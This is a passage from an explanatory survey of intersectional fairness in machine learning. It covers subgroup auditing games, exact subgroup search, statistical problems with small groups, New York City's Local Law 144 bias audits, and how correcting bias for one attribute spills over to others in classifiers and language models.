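2. The Auditor searches for the subgroup with the largest weighted gap, averaged over all the classifiers so far. If the gap exceeds $\gamma$, it adds a penalty of weight $C$ for that subgroup.
3. The Learner trains a new classifier using the average of all the penalties so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for several thousand rounds.
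5. The final classifier picks one of the Learner's classifiers at random for each decision.

The penalties change how much each mistake counts. Suppose a subgroup has too many false positives and makes up 25% of the people whose true label is 0. With an average penalty weight of 2, a false positive counts as 2.5 for a member of the subgroup and 0.5 for anyone else, instead of 1. The Learner can therefore lower its total loss by moving false positives out of the subgroup. If this creates a problem for another subgroup, the Auditor can penalise that one in a later round.

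The two sides can reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy. The resulting classifier is close to the most accurate one that satisfies the fairness limit. This assumes that both algorithms can solve their search problems, which are hard in the worst case.

Kearns and colleagues prove that a more complicated version, which adds random noise to the Learner's choices, gets close to equilibrium in a polynomial number of rounds, though that number can still be very large. For 1,994 records, an accuracy of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 6.6 million rounds. The proof for the simpler version shows only that it reaches equilibrium eventually, with no polynomial limit on the number of rounds.

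### The Communities and Crime experiment

Kearns and colleagues tested the simpler version on a dataset of 1,994 US communities. The task was to predict which communities were among the 30% with the most violent crime, so a false positive was a lower-crime community that the classifier labeled high-crime. The Learner used all 122 features, and the Auditor used 18 that relate mainly to race, including each racial group's share of the population, average income and share of the police force. A subgroup was any set of communities that a weighted score on these 18 features could define. Both algorithms used linear regression to approximate their best move.

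The classifiers' error and unfairness swung widely at first. Most runs had levelled off by 6,000 rounds and were close to convergence by 8,000. By varying $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.029, Kearns and colleagues obtained a range of trade-offs:

| Classifier | Error | Unfairness to the worst subgroup found |
|---|---|---|
| Labels every community lower-crime | about 0.30 | 0 |
| Fairest useful classifier | about 0.21 | 0 |
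| Most accurate classifier | about 0.12 | 0.025 |

An unfairness of 0.025 could mean a gap of 10 percentage points in false-positive rates for a subgroup whose lower-crime communities make up a quarter of all communities in the data. Eliminating the unfairness that the Auditor could find raised the error from about 12% to 21%, still well below the 30% error from ignoring the data.

The game's theory does not guarantee the low unfairness values in the table, which are an experimental finding. Kearns and colleagues set $C$ to 10, and with that setting their theorem allows unfairness to exceed $\gamma$ by at least 0.1, several times the largest unfairness in the table. The evidence for the low values is also limited, because they depend on a regression that might miss the worst subgroup and were measured on the same communities that the Learner trained on.

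### Searching with mixed-integer optimisation

An exact search can show that no subgroup has greater unfairness than the one it found. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) uses solvers for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each attribute value, such as "female" or "over 60", a variable is 1 if the value is part of the subgroup's definition and 0 otherwise. The solver looks for the definition with the greatest unfairness. It can rule out many definitions at once when it can show that none of them has greater unfairness than the worst one found so far. The search can still take exponential time in the worst case, so it does not contradict the hardness result.

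Němeček and colleagues also prove that, under the size-weighted measure from Kearns and colleagues, the subgroup with the greatest unfairness is the one whose share of the people accepted differs most from its share of the people refused. In the opening example, Black men make up half of the people accepted and none of those refused.

They compared their search with GerryFair, the software from Kearns and colleagues, on samples of 50,000 people from five sets of Californian census data. For subgroups defined by a weighted score, their search consistently found greater unfairness than GerryFair did, even though it ran out of time before proving that no subgroup was treated more unfairly. GerryFair could therefore certify a classifier as fair when it is not. For subgroups defined by combinations of attribute values, the solver found the worst-treated subgroup within ten minutes and proved that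 it was the worst.

These combinations are also easier to interpret than weighted scores. In data on travel times, the worst combination was white women. The corresponding weighted score had 18 coefficients, which made it hard to tell who belonged to the subgroup.

To train a fair classifier, Němeček and colleagues start with no fairness constraints. Whenever the solver finds a candidate classifier, a second search looks for a subgroup whose unfairness exceeds the limit. If there is one, the method adds a constraint for that subgroup and continues. Very few of the possible subgroups end up needing a constraint:

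| Dataset | Protected attributes | Possible combinations | Average number constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 1,229 | 3.8 |
| Travel time | 6 | 47,339 | 5.0 |
| Mobility | 11 | 11,567,699 | 0.8 |
| Employment | 11 | 18,381,599 | 22.5 |
| Public health coverage | 12 | 56,008,799 | 9.9 |

The new method's classifiers met the unfairness limit almost exactly on the training data, with at most a modest loss of accuracy. On new data, their unfairness usually exceeded the limit, but mostly by less than 50%. On the public health coverage data, GerryFair was less accurate than the new method and exceeded the limit even in training.

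The method's main weakness is computing time. Each training run could last up to four hours and used data on only 10,000 people. Each search for an unfairly treated subgroup could last up to five minutes, which was not always enough to find the most unfairly treated one in the earlier tests. The classifiers were simple linear models. When Němeček and colleagues tried sets of three logical rules instead, the solver sometimes had trouble finding a classifier that performed well.

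## Groups too small to measure

A search can find the subgroup with the largest gap in a dataset, but chance alone may have produced that gap. A group's selection rate in a sample usually differs from its true rate, which an auditor would see with unlimited data. The typical size of this difference, called the standard error, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for a group of $n$ people with a true rate of $p$. If the true rate is 30%, the standard error is about 1 percentage point for 2,000 people, 4.6 points for 100 and 20 points for 5.

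Groups shrink quickly as attributes are combined. In *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) counted the people in each group of a widely used US census dataset. The smaller gender group has 9,216 people. Splitting by nationality as well (US or other) leaves 963 in the smallest group, and adding race leaves 5.

### Why the largest gap grows with the number of groups

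Suppose a classifier has a true selection rate of 30% for every group, and an auditor has data on 100 people from each. With two groups, the observed rates differ by about 5 percentage points on average. With 40 groups, the highest and lowest rates differ by about 20 points on average, because extreme rates are more likely to occur by chance among more groups. The rates would typically range from about 20% to about 40%, a ratio of about 0.5, so an unbiased classifier would fail the four-fifths test.

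The effect is stronger if the total amount of data is fixed, because more groups then also means smaller ones:

| Number of groups | Expected gap in standard errors | Expected gap, 100 people per group | Expected gap, 4,000 people in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 5.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 3.08 | 14.1 points | 7.1 points |
| 40 | 4.32 | 19.8 points | 19.8 points |

Lum and colleagues found the same problem in every summary measure they tested, including the largest distance from the average. They simulated 5,000 people split equally into 5 to 150 groups, and the measures overstated the true disparities more as the number of groups rose. An analyst could therefore conclude that a model is less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands even when the true disparities are identical.

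Their remedy uses the variance of the groups' rates. On average, chance adds the mean squared standard error to this variance, so they subtract an estimate of that amount. In the example with 100 people per group, chance alone produces a variance of about 21 squared points, and subtracting 21 leaves zero. Confidence intervals need a second correction because the usual method resamples the data, which adds more noise. In 1,000 simulations where all groups had the same true performance, the 95% intervals never contained the true value without this second correction, but did more than 99% of the time with it.

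On the census data, the uncorrected intervals indicated that true-positive rates differed between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero in both cases. The variance measures only the overall spread, so it does not show which group fares worst.

### Is sample size a serious obstacle?

Kearns and colleagues write that estimating rates for exponentially many groups is "not a large obstacle" statistically, while Molina and Loiseau write that measuring intersectional fairness directly from data is impossible. Both are right because they want to measure different things.

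Rearranging the size-weighted gap that Kearns and colleagues use shows why sample size is a minor obstacle for them:

$$P(g)\,\bigl|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid g) - P(\hat{Y}=1)\bigr| = \bigl|P(g, \hat{Y}=1) - P(g)\,P(\hat{Y}=1)\bigr|$$

Every term on the right is a share of the whole population, so its precision depends on the size of the whole dataset. In a dataset of 10,000 people, if the classifier happens to select all 10 members of a group instead of 3, the group's observed rate rises by 70 points, but its weighted gap changes by only about 0.07 points.

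The number of groups also has little effect on the sample size needed to estimate $P(g, \hat{Y}=1)$. Suppose an auditor wants the estimates for all groups to be within 1 percentage point simultaneously, with 95% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 53,000 people are enough for the 1,024 intersections of ten two-group attributes. About 88,000 are enough for the 1,048,576 intersections of twenty such attributes, although most of those groups would then have no members in the data.

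Molina and Loiseau want to protect the worst-treated group whatever its size, so they need each group's own rate. They compare these rates as ratios, which makes the lowest rate especially important. An empty group has no observed rate, and a group with no selected members makes the ratio infinite. With 40 groups of 10 people and a true selection rate of 30% in every group, there is a 68% chance that at least one group has nobody selected.

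### What each choice gives up

Weighting by size gives up protection for small groups. Foulds and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that selects 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. The ratio between the two rates is always 8 to 1, but the weighted measure depends heavily on how large the minority is:

| Minority's share of the population | Minority's gap from the overall rate | Weighted gap |
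|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 points | 0.175 |
| 10% | 63 points | 0.063 |
| 1% | 69 points | 0.007 |

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues point out in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) that some groups get essentially no protection. If the limit on the gap weighted by group size is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can be treated in any way without exceeding the limit. Disadvantaged groups are often underrepresented in data, so the standard may be weakest for the people who most need protection.

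They also object that weighting discourages data collection. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall but 15% accurate for one group. If that group is 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.007. Collecting more data on the group until it makes up 2% doubles the weighted gap to 0.014, so the same model would go from passing a limit of 0.01 to failing it. An auditor could avoid this by taking each group's share from a census instead of the audit data, but small groups would still get little weight.

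Protecting the worst-treated group regardless of its size makes the measured gaps less reliable. A developer who reacts to a gap caused by chance may make a model less accurate for everyone without correcting any bias. Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that no longer weighting groups by size also removes the guarantee that results from a sample will hold in the population. Němeček and colleagues chose the weighted measure for their exact search partly because it handles sparse data, but they concede that it neglects small groups and is therefore inadequate for mitigating intersectional bias.

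### Testing instead of using a fixed limit

Another option is to test whether chance could plausibly explain each gap. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) use a standard large-sample test when at least 30 people inside the group and at least 30 outside it received each decision. Otherwise, they simulate many rates compatible with the data and report a disparity only if the 95% interval for the gap excludes zero.

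How large a group must be to show a disadvantage depends on the overall refusal rate. If a classifier refuses 30% of people overall, a group of 10 needs at least 6 refusals to count as disadvantaged. If it refuses 90% overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all refused. Even without bias, all 35 would be refused about 2.5% of the time, so refusing everyone in a smaller group is weak evidence of bias.

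On the COMPAS reoffending data, a fixed limit of 10 points flagged one small group in about half of 20 random splits. The statistical test found too little evidence to flag the group in any split, but that does not mean the group is treated fairly. Testing many groups also creates false alarms, since 40 tests at the 5% level will flag two groups on average when there is no bias.

Himmelreich and colleagues set a minimum level of performance for every group, instead of requiring equality, and offer two rules that place the burden of proof differently. The "optimist" calls a model fair unless the data show that some group falls below the minimum, while the "pessimist" requires evidence that every group is above it. Suppose the minimum is 70% accuracy and the model is right about 15 of the 20 people in a group. Its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 91%, so it passes the optimist's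 rule and fails the pessimist's. A developer can therefore benefit from having little data under the optimist's rule, but needs more data to pass the pessimist's.

### Minimum sizes, smoothing and pooling

The simplest remedy is to leave out groups below a minimum size. This removes the noisiest rates, but Lum and colleagues warn that it can further marginalise people who are already marginalised. Another option is to merge small groups, as Foulds and colleagues did with Native Americans and "other" in the census data. Merging keeps everyone in the data but hides any differences between the merged groups.

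Bayesian smoothing keeps every group and pulls extreme rates towards a starting assumption, called a prior. For a yes-or-no decision, the version that Foulds and colleagues use as a baseline estimates a group's selection rate as

$$\frac{N_{1,s} + \alpha}{N_s + 2\alpha}$$

where $N_s$ is the number of people in group $s$ and $N_{1,s}$ is how many of them the classifier selected. This is like adding $\alpha$ imaginary selections and $\alpha$ imaginary refusals to every group:

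| Selected | Observed rate | Smoothed, $\alpha = 1$ | Smoothed, $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 30.4% | 33.3% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| 0 of 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 41.7% |
| 0 of 0 | none | 50% | 50% |

Smoothing prevents infinite ratios, and its influence fades as data accumulate. But the estimate for an empty group comes entirely from the prior. Molina and Loiseau say that such a group does not affect the highest and lowest rates, so the measure can miss the worst discrimination. The measure can also show a disparity that nobody observed. If every other group has a rate near 30%, an empty group estimated at 50% has the highest rate. A prior centred on the overall rate would avoid this, but using it would mean assuming that groups without data are treated like everyone else.

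Pooling uses information from related groups. Foulds and colleagues propose a hierarchical logistic regression, in which each intersection's rate follows

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid s) \sim \mathcal{N}(c + \beta \cdot s,\; \sigma^2)$$

The term $c + \beta \cdot s$ predicts a group's result by adding up the effects of its separate attributes, and $\sigma$ controls how far the group can depart from that prediction. Suppose a bank approves 50% of white men, 40% of white women and 40% of Black men. Being a woman and being Black each multiply the odds of approval by two thirds, so the model predicts odds of 4 to 9 for Black women, or about 31%. If the data contain only five Black women, the estimate stays fairly close to 31%. If they contain 500, the estimate depends mostly on Black women's own approval rate.

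The researchers tested how well each method predicted incomes in the census data from people's protected attributes. The table shows the average loss across intersections, where lower is better:

| Method | All training data | 10% of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rates | 0.4366 | 0.4582 |
| Simple smoothing | 0.4359 | 0.4575 |
| Hierarchical regression | 0.4323 | 0.4384 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.4291 | 0.4314 |

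Pooling helped most when data were scarce, while simple smoothing hardly helped. However, pooling works poorly for a small group whose treatment differs from what its separate attributes suggest. For a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women, the additive prediction is 50% for every group. With few Black women in the data, the model would pull their estimated acceptance rate up towards 50%, although the true rate is zero.

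### Probabilistic fairness

Molina and Loiseau suggest limiting how often a large disparity occurs. Let $U$ be the quantity that their bound limits: the absolute log ratio between the rates of two random people's groups for a decision that both received. A classifier is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-probably intersectionally fair if

$$P(U > \varepsilon) \le \delta$$

The definition is easier to interpret if it compares each group with the overall rate instead. With $\delta = 0.001$ and a million people, the expected number facing a disparity greater than $\varepsilon$ is then at most 1,000. Molina and Loiseau argue that it may make little sense for a company to sacrifice accuracy for groups it will almost never serve, and that it may be possible to compensate the few people affected.

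Himmelreich and colleagues object that probabilistic fairness allows severe discrimination as long as few people suffer it, and so does not apply equality consistently. One advantage over weighting by size is that it counts small groups together. Suppose a classifier accepts half of all applicants but refuses everyone in ten groups, each making up 0.5% of the population. Each group's weighted gap is only 0.0025, so all ten pass a limit of 0.01 when checked separately. Under probabilistic fairness, they add up to 5% of people, all twice as likely as average to be refused, which is too many if $\delta$ is 1% and $\varepsilon$ is below $\ln 2$.

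Checking the definition directly still requires each group's rate. Molina and Loiseau's bound avoids this, but it is loose.

### Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool without a bias audit from the past year. Under the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), auditors must calculate each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest rate among the groups. They do this separately for sex, race and ethnicity, and their intersections. The ratio isn't weighted by group size, so in principle the rule protects small groups as much as large ones.

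The final version added an exception that lets an auditor leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still give the reason for leaving the group out, its number of applicants and their selection rate.

Excluding small groups changes the lowest ratio in the city's own example of 2,571 applicants. The only intersectional ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for the 17 Native American women, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. They are one of three intersectional groups under the 2% limit. If the auditor excludes all three, the lowest remaining ratio is 0.806, for Black men.

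The city's second example has only 168 applicants, so even groups of four people are above the limit. The tool scores applicants, and the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The shares range from 25% for Asian women to 75% for two groups of men, one of which has four members, a gap of 50 percentage points. If the 14 intersectional groups had 12 people each and no true differences, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 49 points.

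A group's share of the applicants is a poor test of whether the group is too small to measure. Under a percentage cutoff, an auditor could exclude a group of 1,900 people among 100,000 applicants, even though the standard error of its selection rate would be only about 1 percentage point.

The rule also lets employers combine their data, which makes small groups larger but can hide differences between employers. If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, a term the rule does not define, employers may use test data.

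The New York State Comptroller judged enforcement of New York City’s AI hiring law "ineffective" in December 2025, according to a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In November 2026, another law firm, WilmerHale, advised companies in its briefing *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement from DCWP and to inventory their automated employment tools.

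## What correcting one attribute does to the others

An employer whose audit reveals a gap between men and women may correct only that gap. But everyone affected by the correction also has a race and an age, so gaps between racial groups and between age groups can change too. This side effect, called spillover, can be helpful or harmful.

### Spillover in classifiers

Chen and colleagues measured spillover from their 11 methods on five datasets: census incomes, reoffending, credit card defaults and two surveys of healthcare use. They corrected one of the two attributes in each dataset, measured unfairness on the other, then swapped the two. They used four kinds of model and three measures of unfairness: the gap in selection rates, the gap in true-positive rates, and the average of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. This gave 120 cases for each method.

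On average, unfairness on the ignored attribute rose in 57.5% of cases, but a method with no real effect on that attribute would still appear to increase unfairness in about half of cases by chance. A better indicator is the share of cases with a large and statistically significant increase, which averaged 29.1%.

The last column of the table gives the share of 60 cases in which correcting both attributes together narrowed the largest gap between the four intersectional groups.

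| Method | What it changes | Ignored attribute worse | Large, significant harm | Both corrected: intersections improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Weights of training examples | 49.2% | 2.5% | 90.0% |
| Disparate Impact Remover | Input features | 54.2% | 1.7% | 68.3% |
| Meta Fair Classifier | Training objective | 81.7% | 69.2% | 28.3% |
| Adversarial Debiasing | Training objective | 64.2% | 40.0% | 36.7% |
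| Prejudice Remover | Training objective | 70.8% | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| Equalized Odds Processing | Final decisions | 22.5% | 3.3% | 85.0% |
| Calibrated Equalized Odds | Final decisions | 37.5% | 4.2% | 61.7% |
| Reject Option Classification | Uncertain decisions | 85.0% | 68.3% | 6.7% |
| Fair-SMOTE | Adds synthetic training examples | 88.3% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| MAAT | Combines accurate and fair models | 29.2% | 4.2% | 98.3% |
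| FairMask | Protected attributes in the test data | 50.0% | 18.3% | 93.3% |

How often serious spillover occurs depends on the method. Three methods caused large harm in more than 60% of cases, while five did so in fewer than 5%.

Reject Option Classification shows how the harm can arise. When the model's prediction for someone is uncertain, the method approves members of the disadvantaged group and refuses members of the advantaged one. Chen and colleagues point out that non-white men and white women tend to receive these uncertain predictions, because each group is advantaged on one attribute and disadvantaged on the other.

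Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of four groups. It is unsure about 20 non-white men and 20 white women, and currently approves half of each. Correcting for sex means refusing all 20 of these men and approving all 20 women:

| Approval rate | Before | After correcting for sex |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 60% | 60% |
| Non-white men | 50% | 40% |
| White women | 50% | 60% |
| Non-white women | 40% | 40% |
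| Gap between men and women | 10 points | 0 points |
| Gap between white and non-white people | 10 points | 20 points |

The correction closes the gap between men and women but doubles the racial gap. Non-white women, the group with the lowest approval rate, gain nothing.

Chen and colleagues also suggest that spillover is less harmful when the attributes are more positively correlated. If the same people were advantaged on both attributes, correcting one would also correct the other. Their data fit this idea: the more positively the attributes were correlated, the less often fairness on the ignored one got worse (rank correlation −0.64). The attributes were most negatively correlated in the credit data, where fairness on the ignored attribute got worse in 84.1% of cases when they corrected for sex and 76.5% when they corrected for age.

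However, the evidence is limited to five datasets, with correlations between −0.069 and 0.101. Such weak correlations can explain little on their own. With groups of equal size and a correlation of 0.1, raising women's selection rate by 10 points relative to men's would change the racial gap by only about 1 point. The two healthcare datasets also have almost the same correlation, but the ignored attribute got worse in 64% to 74% of cases in one and about 50% in the other.

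### Correcting classifiers in sequence or jointly

Chen and colleagues corrected both attributes at once because they expected a second correction to undo the first. New training weights for race can disturb the balance that earlier weights created for sex. A model retrained to be fair on race may no longer be fair on sex, and changing decisions to equalise racial groups can reopen a gap between men and women. They did not test this by running the methods in sequence, but an example with reweighting shows that it can happen.

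Suppose the training data contain 400 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 400 Black women, with approval rates of 60%, 50%, 50% and 40%:

| Weighted approval rate | Men | Women | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 58% | 42% | 58% | 42% |
| Reweighted for sex | 50% | 50% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| Then reweighted for race | 48.1% | 51.9% | 50% | 50% |
| Reweighted for all four groups jointly | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

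Reweighting for sex also narrows the racial gap. But reweighting for race afterward puts men almost 4 points behind women, because most of the men are white and the race step reduces the weight of approved white people. Repeating the two steps would gradually shrink this gap, while joint reweighting avoids it.

Joint correction does not always succeed, as the 6.7% for Reject Option Classification shows, and it also reduces performance. Average accuracy fell by 2.1% when Chen and colleagues corrected one attribute and by 2.4% when they corrected two, but the average loss in F-score roughly doubled, from 0.8% to 1.7%. The F-score here gives the favourable and unfavourable labels equal weight, whereas accuracy can hide mistakes on a rare label. In four of the five datasets, fewer than a quarter of people have the favourable outcome.

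Most of that doubling comes from Prejudice Remover, whose loss in F-score rose from 3.4% to 10.4%. For the other ten methods, the average loss rose only from about 0.6% to 0.9%, and reweighting gained 0.2% with two attributes.

A harder test compares each method with a crude alternative, which replaces a growing share of a classifier's decisions with the most common label. This makes the decisions more equal but the model worse for everyone. On average, joint correction offered a better trade-off between fairness and performance than this in only 52.4% of cases, and in another 18.4% it reduced both. MAAT, FairMask and reweighting beat the crude alternative in 77% to 81% of cases.

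### Correlation tuning

Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, propose correlation tuning, a method that corrects attributes one after another without undoing earlier corrections. It changes the recorded protected attribute in some training examples. To correct for sex, it randomly picks men with the favourable label and records them as women until the label is equally common in both groups.

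If the data contain $a$ men with the favourable label and $b$ without it, and $c$ women with the label and $d$ without it, the number of men to change is

$$k = \frac{ad - bc}{b + d}$$

Suppose a bank approved 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Then $k = (60 \times 60 - 40 \times 40)/100 = 20$. After the change, 40 of 80 men and 60 of 120 women in the data are approved, which is 50% of each group.

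This step changes neither the recorded race nor the label of any example, so the relation between race and the label stays the same. Correcting for race afterwards also leaves the correction for sex intact. But this holds only for each attribute separately, so the label may still be more common in some intersectional groups than in others. The altered records are also false, and Xiao and colleagues advise using them only for training.

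Balancing the labels does not remove bias from other inputs that stand in for sex or race. A second version therefore searches for the share of examples that, when changed, gives the best combination of performance and fairness. It can overcorrect the recorded attribute to offset the other inputs.

Xiao and colleagues compared both versions with five other methods on the same five datasets. The table shows the relative change in each gap, where a negative number means less unfairness. LTDD and FairGenerate handle only one attribute at a time, so they have no results for joint correction.

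| Method | Ignored attribute: selection-rate gap | Ignored attribute: true-positive gap | Both corrected: largest selection-rate gap between intersections | Both corrected: largest true-positive gap between intersections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE | +97.2% | +49.6% | −3.2% | −17.4% |
| FairGenerate | +110.5% | +37.5% | – | – |
| LTDD | −1.5% | −0.9% | – | – |
| FairMask | −0.8% | +2.6% | −21.3% | −32.3% |
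| MirrorFair | −1.5% | −3.9% | −44.8% | −19.0% |
| Correlation tuning, formula | −0.9% | −0.2% | −50.3% | −29.5% |
| Correlation tuning, search | −0.4% | +0.1% | −38.5% | −34.0% |

Fair-SMOTE and FairGenerate, which add synthetic examples, roughly doubled the selection-rate gap on the ignored attribute. Balancing the data for one attribute this way can unbalance them for another. The other methods had almost no effect on the ignored attribute on average, but harm in some cases can cancel out gains in others. FairMask's average effect is close to zero here, yet it caused large harm in 18.3% of the cases that Chen and colleagues tested.

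Correlation tuning reduces both measures of intersectional unfairness the most, but the comparison leaves out MAAT, the most consistent method for intersections in the earlier tests. Xiao and colleagues also tested mainly two-group attributes. With three groups, the method would need a rule for choosing which group each changed example should join.

### Which intersectional groups gain and lose

A smaller gap does not show whether the worst-off group gained or the best-off group lost. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, followed four intersectional groups separately while correcting two attributes. They ranked the groups by how often their members had the favourable outcome in the training data, then applied seven methods to 12 tasks. The table counts the statistically significant changes in the resulting 84 cases:

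| Group | Selection rate rose | Selection rate fell | True-positive rate rose | True-positive rate fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most favoured | 15 | 41 | 16 | 39 |
| Second | 23 | 25 | 19 | 23 |
| Third | 38 | 12 | 35 | 12 |
| Least favoured | 57 | 4 | 43 | 4 |

The least favoured group usually gained and the most favoured group often lost. Results for the second group were inconsistent and depended on the method. Adversarial debiasing lowered its selection rate in seven of 12 tasks and raised it in two, while reweighting lowered it in two and raised it in four. An engineer can usually predict which of two groups will gain and which will lose, but when there are four, the middle groups need to be checked separately.

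The gains and losses need not cancel out, although *Software Fairness Dilemma* describes this pattern as zero-sum. MirrorFair, which combines the original model with one trained on data with the protected attributes flipped, raised the overall selection rate by 6.4 points on average, so more people in total received the favourable decision.

The researchers also applied MirrorFair to only the two least favoured groups, keeping the original decisions for everyone else. The most favoured group then had a significantly higher selection rate than under full MirrorFair in eight of 12 tasks, and the two least favoured groups kept their gains. Accuracy was similar in most tasks. But the largest gap in selection rates was significantly wider in six tasks, and the overall selection rate rose by 8.1 points instead of 6.4. A bank with a fixed lending budget might be unable to approve that many more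 applicants.

### Spillover in language models

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* reports a test of spillover in ten language models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers tried to reduce bias about gender, race, religion and profession, one at a time, using four techniques:

- **Logit steering** projects out a bias direction in the model's next-to-last layer.
- **Activation patching** does the same in the last five layers.
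- **BiasEdit** trains small networks to edit some of the model's weights.
- **Prompt debiasing** adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes, with examples.

The researchers measured all four kinds of bias after each of the 160 interventions, using StereoSet, a benchmark that offers three continuations of a sentence. For a sentence about a Hispanic neighbour, one continuation is that he doesn't speak English, another is that he went to college and teaches, and the third is an irrelevant remark about dogs.

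The stereotype score, SS, is the percentage of items for which the model finds the stereotype more likely than its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language score, LMS, is the percentage for which it finds at least one of the two relevant continuations more likely than the irrelevant one. StereoSet combines them into one score, where 100 is ideal:

$$\mathrm{ICAT} = \mathrm{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\mathrm{SS},\, 100 - \mathrm{SS})}{50}$$

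The combined score improved significantly on the targeted bias in only 20.6% of interventions, and it got significantly worse in 31.5% of the checks on other biases.

These figures do not measure how often stereotyping increased. Suppose a model starts with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60, so its combined score is 72. If debiasing reduces the language score to 70 and the stereotype score to 50, the model no longer has a bias toward stereotypes, but its combined score falls to 70, so the result would count as harm.

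Some of the harm looks like general damage to the models. Targeting race lowered the combined score for profession by 3.20 points on average, almost the same as the 3.16 points lost from targeting profession itself. Language scores also fell in seven of the ten models, with larger drops in the smaller ones. If the techniques only traded one bias for another, the targeted bias should have improved.

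The stereotype score alone is a better measure of the targeted bias. BiasEdit lowered it in 72.5% of runs, prompt debiasing in 45%, activation patching in 42.5% and logit steering in 35%. BiasEdit had an advantage because the researchers trained it on StereoSet examples.

The two projection techniques may have done poorly partly because they removed too few directions. For each kind of bias, the researchers compared the model's internal states for paired phrases, such as "Black person" and "White person", and kept only the first principal component. One direction is generally too few for three or more groups, so removing the one between Black and white people might do nothing about a stereotype of Hispanic people. This cannot be the whole explanation, because prompt debiasing uses no direction and did only slightly better.

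Religion had both the largest helpful and the largest harmful spillovers. The researchers suggest that models entangle religion with other social categories, but they also note that religion had few test items, 78 compared with 976 for race. Changing the model's preference on one item moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points for religion and by 0.1 for race, so extreme changes are more likely for religion even without entanglement.

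To reduce spillover, they suggest correcting biases in order of how independent each is of the others. They did not test this, and the reweighting example shows why a later correction may still need to be checked for its effect on an earlier one.

### Does gender training help with other attributes?

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to answer questions about gender fairly. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The questions came from BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark about social bias.

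Half of the BBQ questions are ambiguous. One describes parents choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher and asks which teacher is bad at the job. The text gives no evidence, so a fair model should answer that nobody can tell. The clear version adds that the woman has poor reviews and the man has more experience, so a fair model should answer that it is the woman.

After the gender training, overall accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models. The published averages include the gender questions, most of which the models had seen in training. The averages below cover only the nine other attributes, including transgender identity:

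| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Mistral | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | +13.0 | +5.9 | +3.6 |
| Clear questions | +25.3 | +11.5 | +5.0 |
| Ambiguous questions | +1.1 | +0.3 | +2.1 |
| Physical appearance, clear | +25.1 | +20.3 | +8.8 |
| Physical appearance, ambiguous | −11.0 | −14.3 | −2.4 |

(Two of Qwen's published starting scores for ambiguous questions contradict its overall scores, so its average here uses the values that the overall scores imply.)

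Almost all the improvement for Mistral and Llama was on clear questions. On ambiguous questions about physical appearance, all three models got significantly worse. Llama also lost 5.6 points on sexual orientation and 4.0 on disability.

The models had to answer with a single letter, but better formatting does not seem to explain their overall gains. Before the training, Qwen already gave a valid answer to virtually every question, and Llama to at least 98% of the questions on each attribute. Mistral gave valid answers to about 90% to 95% of questions before the training and about 99% afterwards, but its accuracy scores count only valid answers. Counting invalid answers as wrong would make its overall gain larger and reduce its loss on ambiguous questions about physical appearance from 11.0 to 7.6 points.

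A more likely explanation is that the models began naming a person more often. This helps when the text contains the evidence and hurts when it doesn't, as happened with physical appearance. The models may also have learned how BBQ works, for example that the correct answer for a short text is usually that nobody can tell. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate learning about fairness from learning the format, because they trained and tested on the same benchmark.

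On ambiguous questions, the models became more likely to judge people without evidence, which is a problem in itself. But their lower accuracy on these questions is not direct evidence of more stereotyping, because a wrong answer lowers accuracy by the same amount whether it follows a stereotype or contradicts it.

### Evidence of helpful spillover

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, report that correcting gender and race also reduced other biases. Their method, HEIMAT, creates prompts that are identical except for the group they mention, such as a young woman or a young man who works in a hospital. It then trains the model to continue all of them in the same way. If $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are the model's predictions for $n$ such prompts and $\bar{p}$ is their average, the training minimises

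$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \bar{p})$$

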